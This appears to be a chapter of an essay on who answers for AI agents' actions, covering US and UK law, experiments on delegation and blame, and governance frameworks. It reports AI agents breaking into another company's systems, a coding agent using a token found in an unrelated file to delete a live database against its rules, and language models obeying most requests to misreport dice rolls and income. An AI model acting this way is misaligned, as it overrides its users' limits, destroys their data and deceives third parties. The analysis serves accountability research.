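Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued at an event on 25 September 2026 that talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid blame (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He wants to apply existing consumer-protection and product-liability law before considering new legislation. Reports the week after the event confirmed that the FTC was investigating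 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ferguson is right that software shouldn't be a scapegoat. But his example assumes that someone told the tool to do what it did, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Like Rehak, he could hold companies responsible without calling their systems tools. His sense of "tool" is close to DeMott's view that programs are instruments because they can't hold rights or owe obligations. Calling a program a tool in this sense doesn't imply that a person made the relevant choices.

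Consumer-protection law may not fit the incident well either. The FTC's main statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and MLex (2026) reports that some observers think consumer law may be a poor match for accidents during internal tests of products that weren't for sale.

Five days after Ferguson spoke, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee about a different gap. In a thought experiment quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), he said that any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the difference matters a great deal in law, because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must also be ready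 to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

American courts can convict a company of a crime, such as hacking, that an employee commits in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit. The court can attribute the employee's intent to the company. If a program does the hacking, there may be no person whose intent the court can attribute in this way. Treating the program as merely an instrument makes it easy to hold companies to contracts, but it makes this problem worse because an instrument has no intent of its own.

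Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks that after several incidents a company can no longer claim that it didn't know what its agents could do. This is a good argument for negligence, because a company that has seen its agents break out once should expect it to happen again, but a weaker one for intent. A haulage firm knows that some of its lorries will eventually crash, but it doesn't intend the crashes. Prosecutors might do better to argue wilful blindness, for which they would have to show that people at the company believed a break-in was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

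Courts could adopt Gervais and Nay's view of intent as a way to allocate responsibility, and infer it from what the system did. That would close the gap, but it would be a large step in criminal law. Defendants normally get the benefit of the doubt about what a statute covers, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by unauthorised means. It would be odd to imprison a manager for an intention that existed only in the conduct of a program she had told to do something else.

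Courts were still deciding civil versions of these questions in 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a suit that a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed against OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group seeks no damages but asks for an order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, reported in May 2026 that a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, was considering how computer-access laws apply to agents that visit websites for their users. The same court had held in 2016 that a company broke federal law by continuing to enter Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. The user's permission matters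 more if the judges see an AI agent as an extension of its user, but the website's objection to the provider may be decisive if they see the agent as the provider's software.

Ohm suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or other fault, when AI agents cause death, serious physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also raised the idea of a new right for consumers to sue developers and deployers over hacking by agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others.

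### Laws that decide what autonomy changes

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal attributed this argument to Air Canada, and California's courts can now reject it without discussing what kind of thing a chatbot is. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) lists AB 316 among the laws that companies running agents should worry about.

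AB 316 only prevents developers and users from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A person who sues must still prove the rest of the case, which often includes showing that the defendant was careless. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault. So a company can't argue that "the agent did it by itself", but it can argue that "no careful company would have expected the agent to do that", and the two arguments will often rest on the same facts. The statute also doesn't settle whether the developer or the user is responsible.

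Britain has taken a different approach to cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is in control. Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must first satisfy the government that it can bear it. The person in the seat keeps other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

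If the car runs a red light, nobody, including the developer, faces the charge that a human driver would have faced. Regulators can instead fine the developer, order changes or suspend the authorisation, and it is a crime for the developer to mislead them about safety. People injured in a crash can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier Act from 2018, so they don't have to prove what went wrong in the code. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

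The Act's treatment of the person in the seat depends on whether the vehicle is travelling autonomously. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the drive with a view to immediate intervention. The definition doesn't depend on how much choice the software has along the way.

AB 316 and the British Act differ in how they treat a user who says that the machine was in control, though they don't conflict, because AB 316 concerns civil claims and the British immunity concerns criminal charges. In Britain this argument can defeat a driving charge, because a named company has accepted responsibility in advance and regulators have checked its system. Nobody has authorised the refund agent in this way. If the law excused the refund company because its agent worked unattended, nobody else would be responsible unless the vendor had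 agreed to be.

The British scheme also has a rule for handing control back. The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the person in the seat a set period to take over. That person's immunity ends when the period does, even if they have done nothing. This is fair only if the warning is clear and leaves enough time, and the Act requires both. A refund agent also hands back control when it passes 50 difficult claims to a clerk five minutes before closing, but no equivalent rule protects the clerk.

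## How delegating to AI changes conduct and blame

The law determines who is civilly or criminally liable for a delegated choice. People also judge one another informally, and a manager who expects less blame for a decision if she delegates it has a reason to do so. Delegating might also change what she is willing to ask for. Researchers have tested both possibilities, first with human delegates and later with software.

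### Passing an unpopular choice to another person

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes an advertisement from a firm that supplies temporary executives to troubled companies. The firm said its executives could make the unpopular decisions and then move on, leaving the next permanent boss "untainted by any residual negative feelings". The paper tests whether delegating an unpopular decision does shift the blame for it.

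In the main experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four for real money. Player A, the principal, had to divide 20 points either fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and player B and 1 each for the two receivers. A could choose the split or pass the choice to B, who could not refuse. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time.

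| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die version: A chose the unfair split | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die version: A delegated and the die chose the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by 69%. Players seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when nobody could. Delegating also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, the pattern of punishment stayed the same and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

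Delegating to the die cut A's punishment by 36%, less than delegating to a human did. Delegating to a human shifted punishment from A to the delegate and hardly changed the total, while delegating to the die reduced the total by about a quarter.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain these results with a measure of responsibility. Let p be the chance of an unfair split before anyone acts, and q the chance once A has delegated. If q is larger than p and B then chooses the unfair split,

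A's share of responsibility = (q − p) / (1 − p),

B's share of responsibility = (1 − q) / (1 − p).

Based on people's choices in the main experiment, p was 0.39 and q was 0.40, so A's share was about 2%. Receivers punished A more than that share implies, taking from A about a quarter of the points they took from the two players. Still, the measure predicted punishment better than the inequality of the result or the unkindness of each player's choice did.

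Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility assigns no share to chance, because they assume that only people can be responsible. It is unclear whether a refund agent should count as player B, who is a person, or as the die. A manager who delegates to the agent escapes most of the punishment if customers see it as B, but still receives most of it if they see it as the die.

### What people ask a machine to do

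Delegation can also affect how honest people are. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the dice rolls themselves, and the others had to delegate the reporting to a program in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those given the choice delegated, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study.

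| Who reports | What the participant specifies | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | 95% |
| A program that follows explicit rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | One of three sets of example reports: honest, partly false or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program that pursues a general goal | A position on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

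Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly deny asking for a lie, but a person can turn a dial towards profit without spelling the lie out, much as a client in open delegation never has to name the action. A manager who would never write "reject valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain" might be comfortable telling the refund agent to cut refunds by 30%.

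This explanation is incomplete, because honesty also declined when people used explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The 15% figure also needs care, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have been classed as honest 14% of the time, and a person one notch away from full accuracy was classed as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead, so the categories did not create the effect, though they may exaggerate it.

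The program behind the dial had almost no discretion. It converted the dial's position into a total between 35 and 60, then changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to that total. The participant therefore set the amount of cheating, and the program determined only which rolls to change. So a system can give its user moral cover without making any important choice itself.

### Whether the delegate refuses

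In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human delegate and once for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no reliable evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human.

Language models obeyed requests to cheat far more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, whom they paid for matching what the principal wanted. Across the die task and a later one about tax, the people obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while the models obeyed roughly 60% to 95%. In the die task without added warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

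Delegating to AI could considerably increase the total amount of cheating even if principals are no more dishonest than before. In the die task, 55 of the 390 principals, or 14%, asked the model to cheat fully. If 95% of models and 40% of people comply with such requests, full cheating occurs in about 13% of cases with models and fewer than 6% with people. Human delegates act as a check on their principals, and a company that replaces its clerks with software loses that check, probably unintentionally.

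In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income. The Red Cross received 35% of what was reported, so under-reporting reduced its share. Here participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human delegates to declare 85.0%. The models obeyed most requests for full cheating, though fewer than in the die task.

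Warnings helped, though the gentler ones often failed. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4 in the die task but not on the three newer models. A flat prohibition on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's message, worked best. A principal who wants to cheat will not add one, so the company would have to insert it and would need to know in advance which lies to forbid.

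Participants in the die task came from an online panel and could gain at most 25 cents by lying, so the percentages probably don't apply to a manager with a bonus at stake. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. The results about principals in the first two studies don't depend on any language model, so they should remain valid longer.

Delegating doesn't always make people behave worse. In experiments such as the one in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed an agent to play for them. Committing to a plan in advance may help when people are tempted to hold back and let others contribute. Setting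 Köbis's dial also commits people in advance, but the plan they commit to can be dishonest.

### Cause, blame and punishment

The dice experiments measure how principals behave, and the Zurich game measures how others treat them. Neither directly addresses who caused the harm or who deserves blame, and studies of AI often conflate these questions.

- *Cause* concerns whose action or failure to act brought the harm about.
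- *Blame* concerns who deserves moral criticism, given what they knew, intended and could control.
- *Punishment* concerns who should suffer a cost for it.

If the refund agent reports Ms Ortiz as a fraudster because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, it has caused harm, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. If a manager orders a fraudulent payment and the system blocks it, the manager deserves blame although no money was lost. A company might not punish a clerk who deserves some blame, because it wants other clerks to report their mistakes.

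Bartling and Fischbacher treat punishment as a measure of responsibility. This works only if people punish in proportion to the responsibility they see. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which they did not. Decision-makers either kept 100 points or kept 60 and gave 40 to a charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 evaluators could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-makers.

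Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing people who had acted selfishly without advice, 4.35 on those who had followed selfish advice from a person, and 4.33 on those who had followed it from an AI. They rated the followers of AI advice as more responsible than the followers of human advice, even though they punished the two groups almost equally.

The responsibility question was exploratory, and it used a single scale running from the decision-maker to the advisor, so a higher rating for one meant a lower rating for the other. Evaluators also could not punish the advisor, unlike the receivers in Zurich, who could choose between A and B. Because taking advice is not delegation, these decision-makers were more like the clerk who uses the recommender than the company that runs the refund agent.

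Handing an unfair choice to a machine may not make it look any better to others. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), experiment participants judged an unfair division of money less socially appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human did. These judgements were about the act, so they do not show how much of the disapproval falls on the person who delegated.

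### When the AI chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about cause and blame separately. About 160 people from an online panel in Britain and the United States each read one version of a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. The versions differed in how much the system chose:

- With low freedom, the user, Henry Brown, tells the system to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
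- With medium freedom, he asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank.
- With high freedom, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The system concludes that money would increase its own influence, and it chooses both the goal and the hacking.

In another study, about 160 new participants read the first or second version with a developer added. In the low-freedom story, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-freedom story, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown went shopping while it worked. Participants rated everyone on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100.

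| Story | User: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low freedom | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not in the story |
| Medium freedom | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not in the story |
| High freedom | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | Not in the story |
| Low freedom, with developer | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| Medium freedom, with developer | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

In the stories without a developer, the gaps between ratings of the user and the AI were moderate to large. From low to high freedom, the gaps for cause were 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58 standard deviations of the difference between the two ratings, and the gaps for blame were 0.96, 0.48 and 0.44. When the AI only followed orders, participants gave it a fair amount of causal responsibility but noticeably less blame, as one would expect if they distinguish the two ideas.

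Participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the means, and letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference. Discretion therefore seems to matter more to ordinary judgements than self-determination. In the high-freedom story, the user, Brown, asked for nothing but still received 49 for blame. Some participants may have wanted a human to blame, or may have used the middle of the scale when they were unsure.

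A bigger problem is that the low- and medium-freedom stories also differ in the user's intent. In the first, Brown is malicious and orders a crime, while in the second he makes a vague but innocent request. He may get less blame in the second story because he meant no harm, regardless of the AI's freedom. To separate the effects of intent and freedom, researchers would need a story about a user who hopes for a crime but keeps his instructions vague, like the participants who turned Köbis's dial to profit. None of these experiments measures how much others would blame such a user.

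Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the vague instruction and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. People apparently hold a human to a higher standard than an AI for the same choice.

Blame also depended on who else was in the story. Adding the developer to the medium-freedom story lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, though the shopping trip should, if anything, have raised it. The drop was only just statistically significant, and the AI's rating stayed about the same. When the researchers instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and another program that carried it out, the user's blame fell to 28 and his causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although he had done exactly the same thing. A company that explains its software in technical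 detail after an accident might reduce the blame on whoever gave the instructions, whether or not it intends to.

### Employees who share a task with an AI

Workplace experiments appear to show the reverse, with people blaming the human more when an AI is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system. The two-member team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants then placed responsibility on a scale between the two members, sometimes imagining themselves as the employee.

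The human employee received 7 to 14 more points, out of 100, when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. In one study, participants who imagined lending too much gave themselves 59 points with an AI partner and 48 with a human one. The effect was smallest in the first study, where participants gave themselves 48 points with an AI partner, slightly below the midpoint, and 41 with a human one.

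Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants seeing the AI as less autonomous, or less free to act independently, than a human colleague. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. That is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have been justifying their earlier answer. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four concern imaginary bank loans.

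A difference in what participants were told may explain the seemingly conflicting results. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, whereas participants who read the loan stories weren't told which team member made the mistake. When people don't know who made a decision, they seem to assume that the human did. If a company keeps no record of what its AI refund agent decided, people may therefore blame the clerk for the agent's mistakes.

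### From blaming an AI to holding it accountable

Accountability means having to answer for a decision. Blaming an AI system does not oblige anyone to do that, so a blame score of 74 out of 100 does not show that the public regards AI systems as accountable. The people who blamed the AI for the bank hack had no way to question it, and the bank's customers could not recover any money from it.

The scores may not show that people think software can deserve blame. Participants rated the AI because the researchers asked them to. Anyone who thought blame doesn't apply to software could only answer 0, the same answer as someone who thought the AI could deserve blame but had done nothing wrong. Blaming the AI also did not excuse people, since participants who gave it 68 gave the developer 82.

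Accountability may reasonably be seen as starting with a social practice, but treating AI systems as accountable would not be enough to make them so. Courts fine companies, which also have no minds, but a company has money to lose and directors who will change how it behaves to keep that money. A fine on the refund agent would come out of the company's account. Switching the agent off would stop further mistakes, as repairing a machine would, but it would not make anyone explain the earlier ones.

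Public blame still matters because it affects incentives. If customers direct their anger at the refund agent, its managers may feel less pressure to fix it and be more tempted to have it make unpopular decisions. We don't yet know whether the managers would escape punishment. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the Zurich game with a language model in place of player B and measuring how many points the receivers took from A.

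Blame does not reliably show that a person is accountable, either. Participants in the loan studies accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI, although nothing they read suggested that the mistake was theirs. An employer who treated that feeling as evidence of accountability could easily blame low-ranking staff for an error they had no power to prevent.

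## Who answers for the system inside an organisation

Suppose the refund agent closes Ms Ortiz's account for suspected fraud, but she runs a guest house and really did break nine kettles. The company may owe her something, and outsiders may blame the software, but the company still has to decide which of its own people must explain the closure, and to whom.

### What it takes to answer for a decision

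In a widely used account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The forum is any person or body with standing to demand an explanation, such as a manager, a board, a court or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Under this definition, a chief executive who publishes a long apology but takes no questions is not accountable, because the forum cannot question her.

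| Part of accountability | What the refund agent can do | Where a person must stand in |
|---|---|---|
| Being the actor | Close the account, but not owe anyone an explanation | Someone must have the duty to explain |
| Explanation | Supply records, and text that reads like reasons | Someone must check the text against the records |
| Questions and judgement | Respond to questions about the closure | Someone must say why the agent could close accounts at all |
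| Consequences | Lose permissions or go offline, at no cost to itself | Someone must have something to lose |

On the surface, the agent does best at explanation. When asked why it closed the account, it produces a fluent paragraph within seconds, but it writes that paragraph after the event and may not describe how it reached the decision. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that policymakers should replace such self-reports with records that the surrounding computer systems capture at the time. This seems right for establishing what happened. Records are less good at showing why, so an investigator might still use the agent's own explanation as a lead to check.

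A board can conclude that the account closure was wrong whatever the agent writes, so it hardly needs the agent's cooperation to judge the decision. Imposing consequences is harder, because taking away the agent's power to close accounts only fixes a fault rather than penalising the agent.

### Why it can look as if nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can reliably predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible. The refund agent may not learn anything between claims, but the argument still applies because nobody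 could have predicted how it would handle nine kettles.

A second difficulty is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. At the refund desk, several parties each did something small and defensible. A vendor trained the model, an engineer connected it to the customer accounts, one manager wrote "resolve complaints fairly" and another asked for a crackdown on fraud.

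Management accountants add that, in fairness, a manager should answer only for what she can control. A shop manager's bonus shouldn't depend on the exchange rate. By the same reasoning, the head of customer service might say that she never controlled what the agent concluded about Ms Ortiz.

These arguments are strongest as arguments about blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for managing disasters, summarises work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that distinguishes four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why something happened. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The company may be unable to fill a culpability gap, because perhaps nobody deserved blame for the closure. But it can fill the others by deciding in advance who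 will explain the agent's decisions and who can stop it.

### Tracing the choices people did make

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that people selected the model, approved its instructions, connected it to other systems, issued its credentials and decided whether to record its actions. They controlled these choices even if they did not control the output. If an organisation let an unpredictable system close accounts, saying that nobody could have predicted a particular closure is therefore a poor defence of that decision.

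This also weakens the appeal to controllability. The head of customer service did not control the conclusion about Ms Ortiz, but she could have required a clerk to confirm every closure. Companies don't follow the controllability principle very strictly anyway. Robert Simons, a management scholar at Harvard, argued in *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005) that firms may deliberately hold managers accountable for more than they control, to make them look for help and new ideas. That might be reasonable for a department head who can renegotiate a contract or hire staff, but it is much less reasonable for a clerk working through a queue.

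Tracing choices can produce a dozen names, however, which brings back the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can treat the whole organisation as the actor, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. The company can answer to Ms Ortiz as a single actor, but its board cannot discipline "the company". Judging individual contributions is the fairest method inside the organisation, but it works only if somebody recorded who contributed what.

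It is better to name the responsible person beforehand, provided she has the means to do the job. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives two conditions for anyone who answers for an outcome: discretion and an aversion to punishment. The refund agent meets only the first condition, and some employees meet only the second.

### The moral crumple zone

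In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over it. The operator then shields the technology and everyone else's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a confused crew. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her finding that the primary causes lay "in the interactions between automation and human", which no certificate covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be said to have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar risk in hospitals, where a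 nurse may be blamed for not noticing that a chatbot recommended medicines that shouldn't be combined.

An operator in a crumple zone may still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. American investigators criticised her, but also Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed in her duty. But the criminal case held only her responsible, although Uber had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly.

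The refund clerk with 72 seconds for each proposal is in a similar position. If she approves the closure of Ms Ortiz's account, her name is on the decision. A fair investigation would ask whether she could see the guest house's address, had time to look and could have refused. She may not raise these points herself, since Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants accepted more responsibility for a mistake when their partner was an AI.

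### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied how this works in ordinary jobs. They interviewed 16 people in the United States at their workplaces, for about an hour and a half each, and had them demonstrate the systems they used. They found that the software played three roles.

- As an *assistant*, it supported six doctors who made the final decision. They wanted to know when a result might be unreliable, for example because a scan differed from the images used in training.
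- As an *arbiter*, it approved or refused loans, and five bank employees passed the result on to customers.
- As a *manager*, it set the expected course of action for five people, including crew at a restaurant chain and a recruiting director. They could depart from its output, but had to justify doing so.

The bank employees had the clearest mismatch between authority and accountability. One said of customers refused a loan, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only tell the one refused that he didn't know why. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". Two branch managers also saw refusals that ignored the reason for a past bankruptcy, such as medical bills or a natural disaster, and had few ways to add that information or change the result.

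In Bovens's terms, the bank employee faces the customer's questions and anger without the knowledge to explain the decision or the power to correct it. An explanation written only for the employee would not be enough. Lee and colleagues recommend giving her both explanations she can pass on to the customer, including what change would have led to a different answer, and a formal way to send unusual cases back.

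The people whose software acted as a manager had a subtler problem, which was a strong incentive to agree with it. The recruiting director said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee there has to answer for disagreeing but not for agreeing. The refund company would create the same incentive if it asked clerks to give reasons only when they overruled the agent.

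The study had 16 participants, mostly recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Each role also appeared in only one field of work. All the arbiters were in banks, so some of the employees' complaints may be about lending rather than about arbiters in general.

The study also counted rule-based systems as having agency if they played a consequential part in the work, so some of the loan systems might be tools in the strict sense. This makes little difference to the employee who has to explain the decision. A clerk who has to tell customers that a refund script rejected their requests is also an explainer-of-record, though someone in her company can look up the rule.

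### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it lost its live database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tries out changes. It found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs. Cursor found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command to delete the volume.

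The volume held the live data and its backups. Deleting them took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning staff at car-rental desks could not find arriving customers' bookings. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that Crane confirmed the recovery of the lost data on the Monday.

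Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Newspapers called the reply a confession. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but other facts support parts of this one. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules.

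One of those rules was narrower than the headlines suggest, because it forbade only destructive "git commands", which change the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. In its reply, the agent treated the rule as covering the deletion, as the people who wrote it would certainly have wanted, and also quoted a blunter rule against guessing. Even so, a company that relies on written rules also depends on the agent to extend them sensibly to cases nobody listed.

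Brinsa writes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been handed. "Handed" is slightly too strong, since nobody had given the agent the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it allowed much more than that and was left where the agent could find it. The distinction between rules and access still explains why the command worked. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company's system accepted the request as it would have from any authorised program.

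Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that he had no warning of how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because none of the types Abdelwahab lists is limited to a kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably need access to the live environment, where the database was, so a narrower token might not have protected it.

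Several organisations therefore have something to explain, and each has a different question to answer.

| Party | Question it should answer |
|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | Why did the model treat deletion as a reasonable fix, and use a token it found in an unrelated file, instead of asking? |
| Product maker (Cursor) | Why did the "Destructive Guardrails" in its documentation not stop the command? |
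| Infrastructure provider (Railway) | Why could one command destroy live data and its backups at once, when people using the website had 48 hours to undo the same action? |
| Company (PocketOS) | Why was a token with such wide powers in a file the agent could read, and why was there no recent backup elsewhere? |
| User who set the task | What did they ask for, and which commands had they allowed the agent to run without approval? |

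Railway has answered its question best, by delaying every such deletion, including that of backups, by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted at the time that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane concentrates on the two vendors in his account and asks less about his own company, which is unsurprising given that he had already contacted lawyers when he wrote it. The public AI Incident Database lists Cursor, its parent Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. It does not list Railway as either, though Railway's design did much to determine the damage.

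PocketOS's customers had no reason to sort any of this out before complaining. They had bought a service from PocketOS, and PocketOS could take up the matter with its suppliers.

### From a named owner to revocation

A company can decide most questions about who answers for an AI system before anything goes wrong. The most useful guides are the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026).

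The process begins with a named owner. The World Economic Forum wants one for each of five decisions: setting the agent's role, granting its authority, accepting the risk, supervising its most consequential actions and approving changes. One of these owners, the deployment owner, remains accountable for what the agent does in its workflow. Without that, dividing the decisions among five people could easily recreate the problem of many hands. If an employee builds an agent without approval, the Forum would bring it into the formal process once it touches company systems, works across teams or does anything consequential.

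The owner then needs a *written mandate*. The World Economic Forum's version, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), has seven sections covering the agent's identity and scope, the setting it works in, its authority, the technical controls, the evidence that it is ready, a log of incidents and changes, and the sign-offs. Each deployment has its own profile, so the same software could have wide powers in one department and almost none in another. A short version for the refund agent might look like this.

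| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle complaints about goods bought on the website |
| Permitted | Refund up to $200 to the card that paid |
| Only with a clerk's approval | Refund more than $200, or pay by bank transfer |
| Prohibited | Close accounts, or report customers for fraud |
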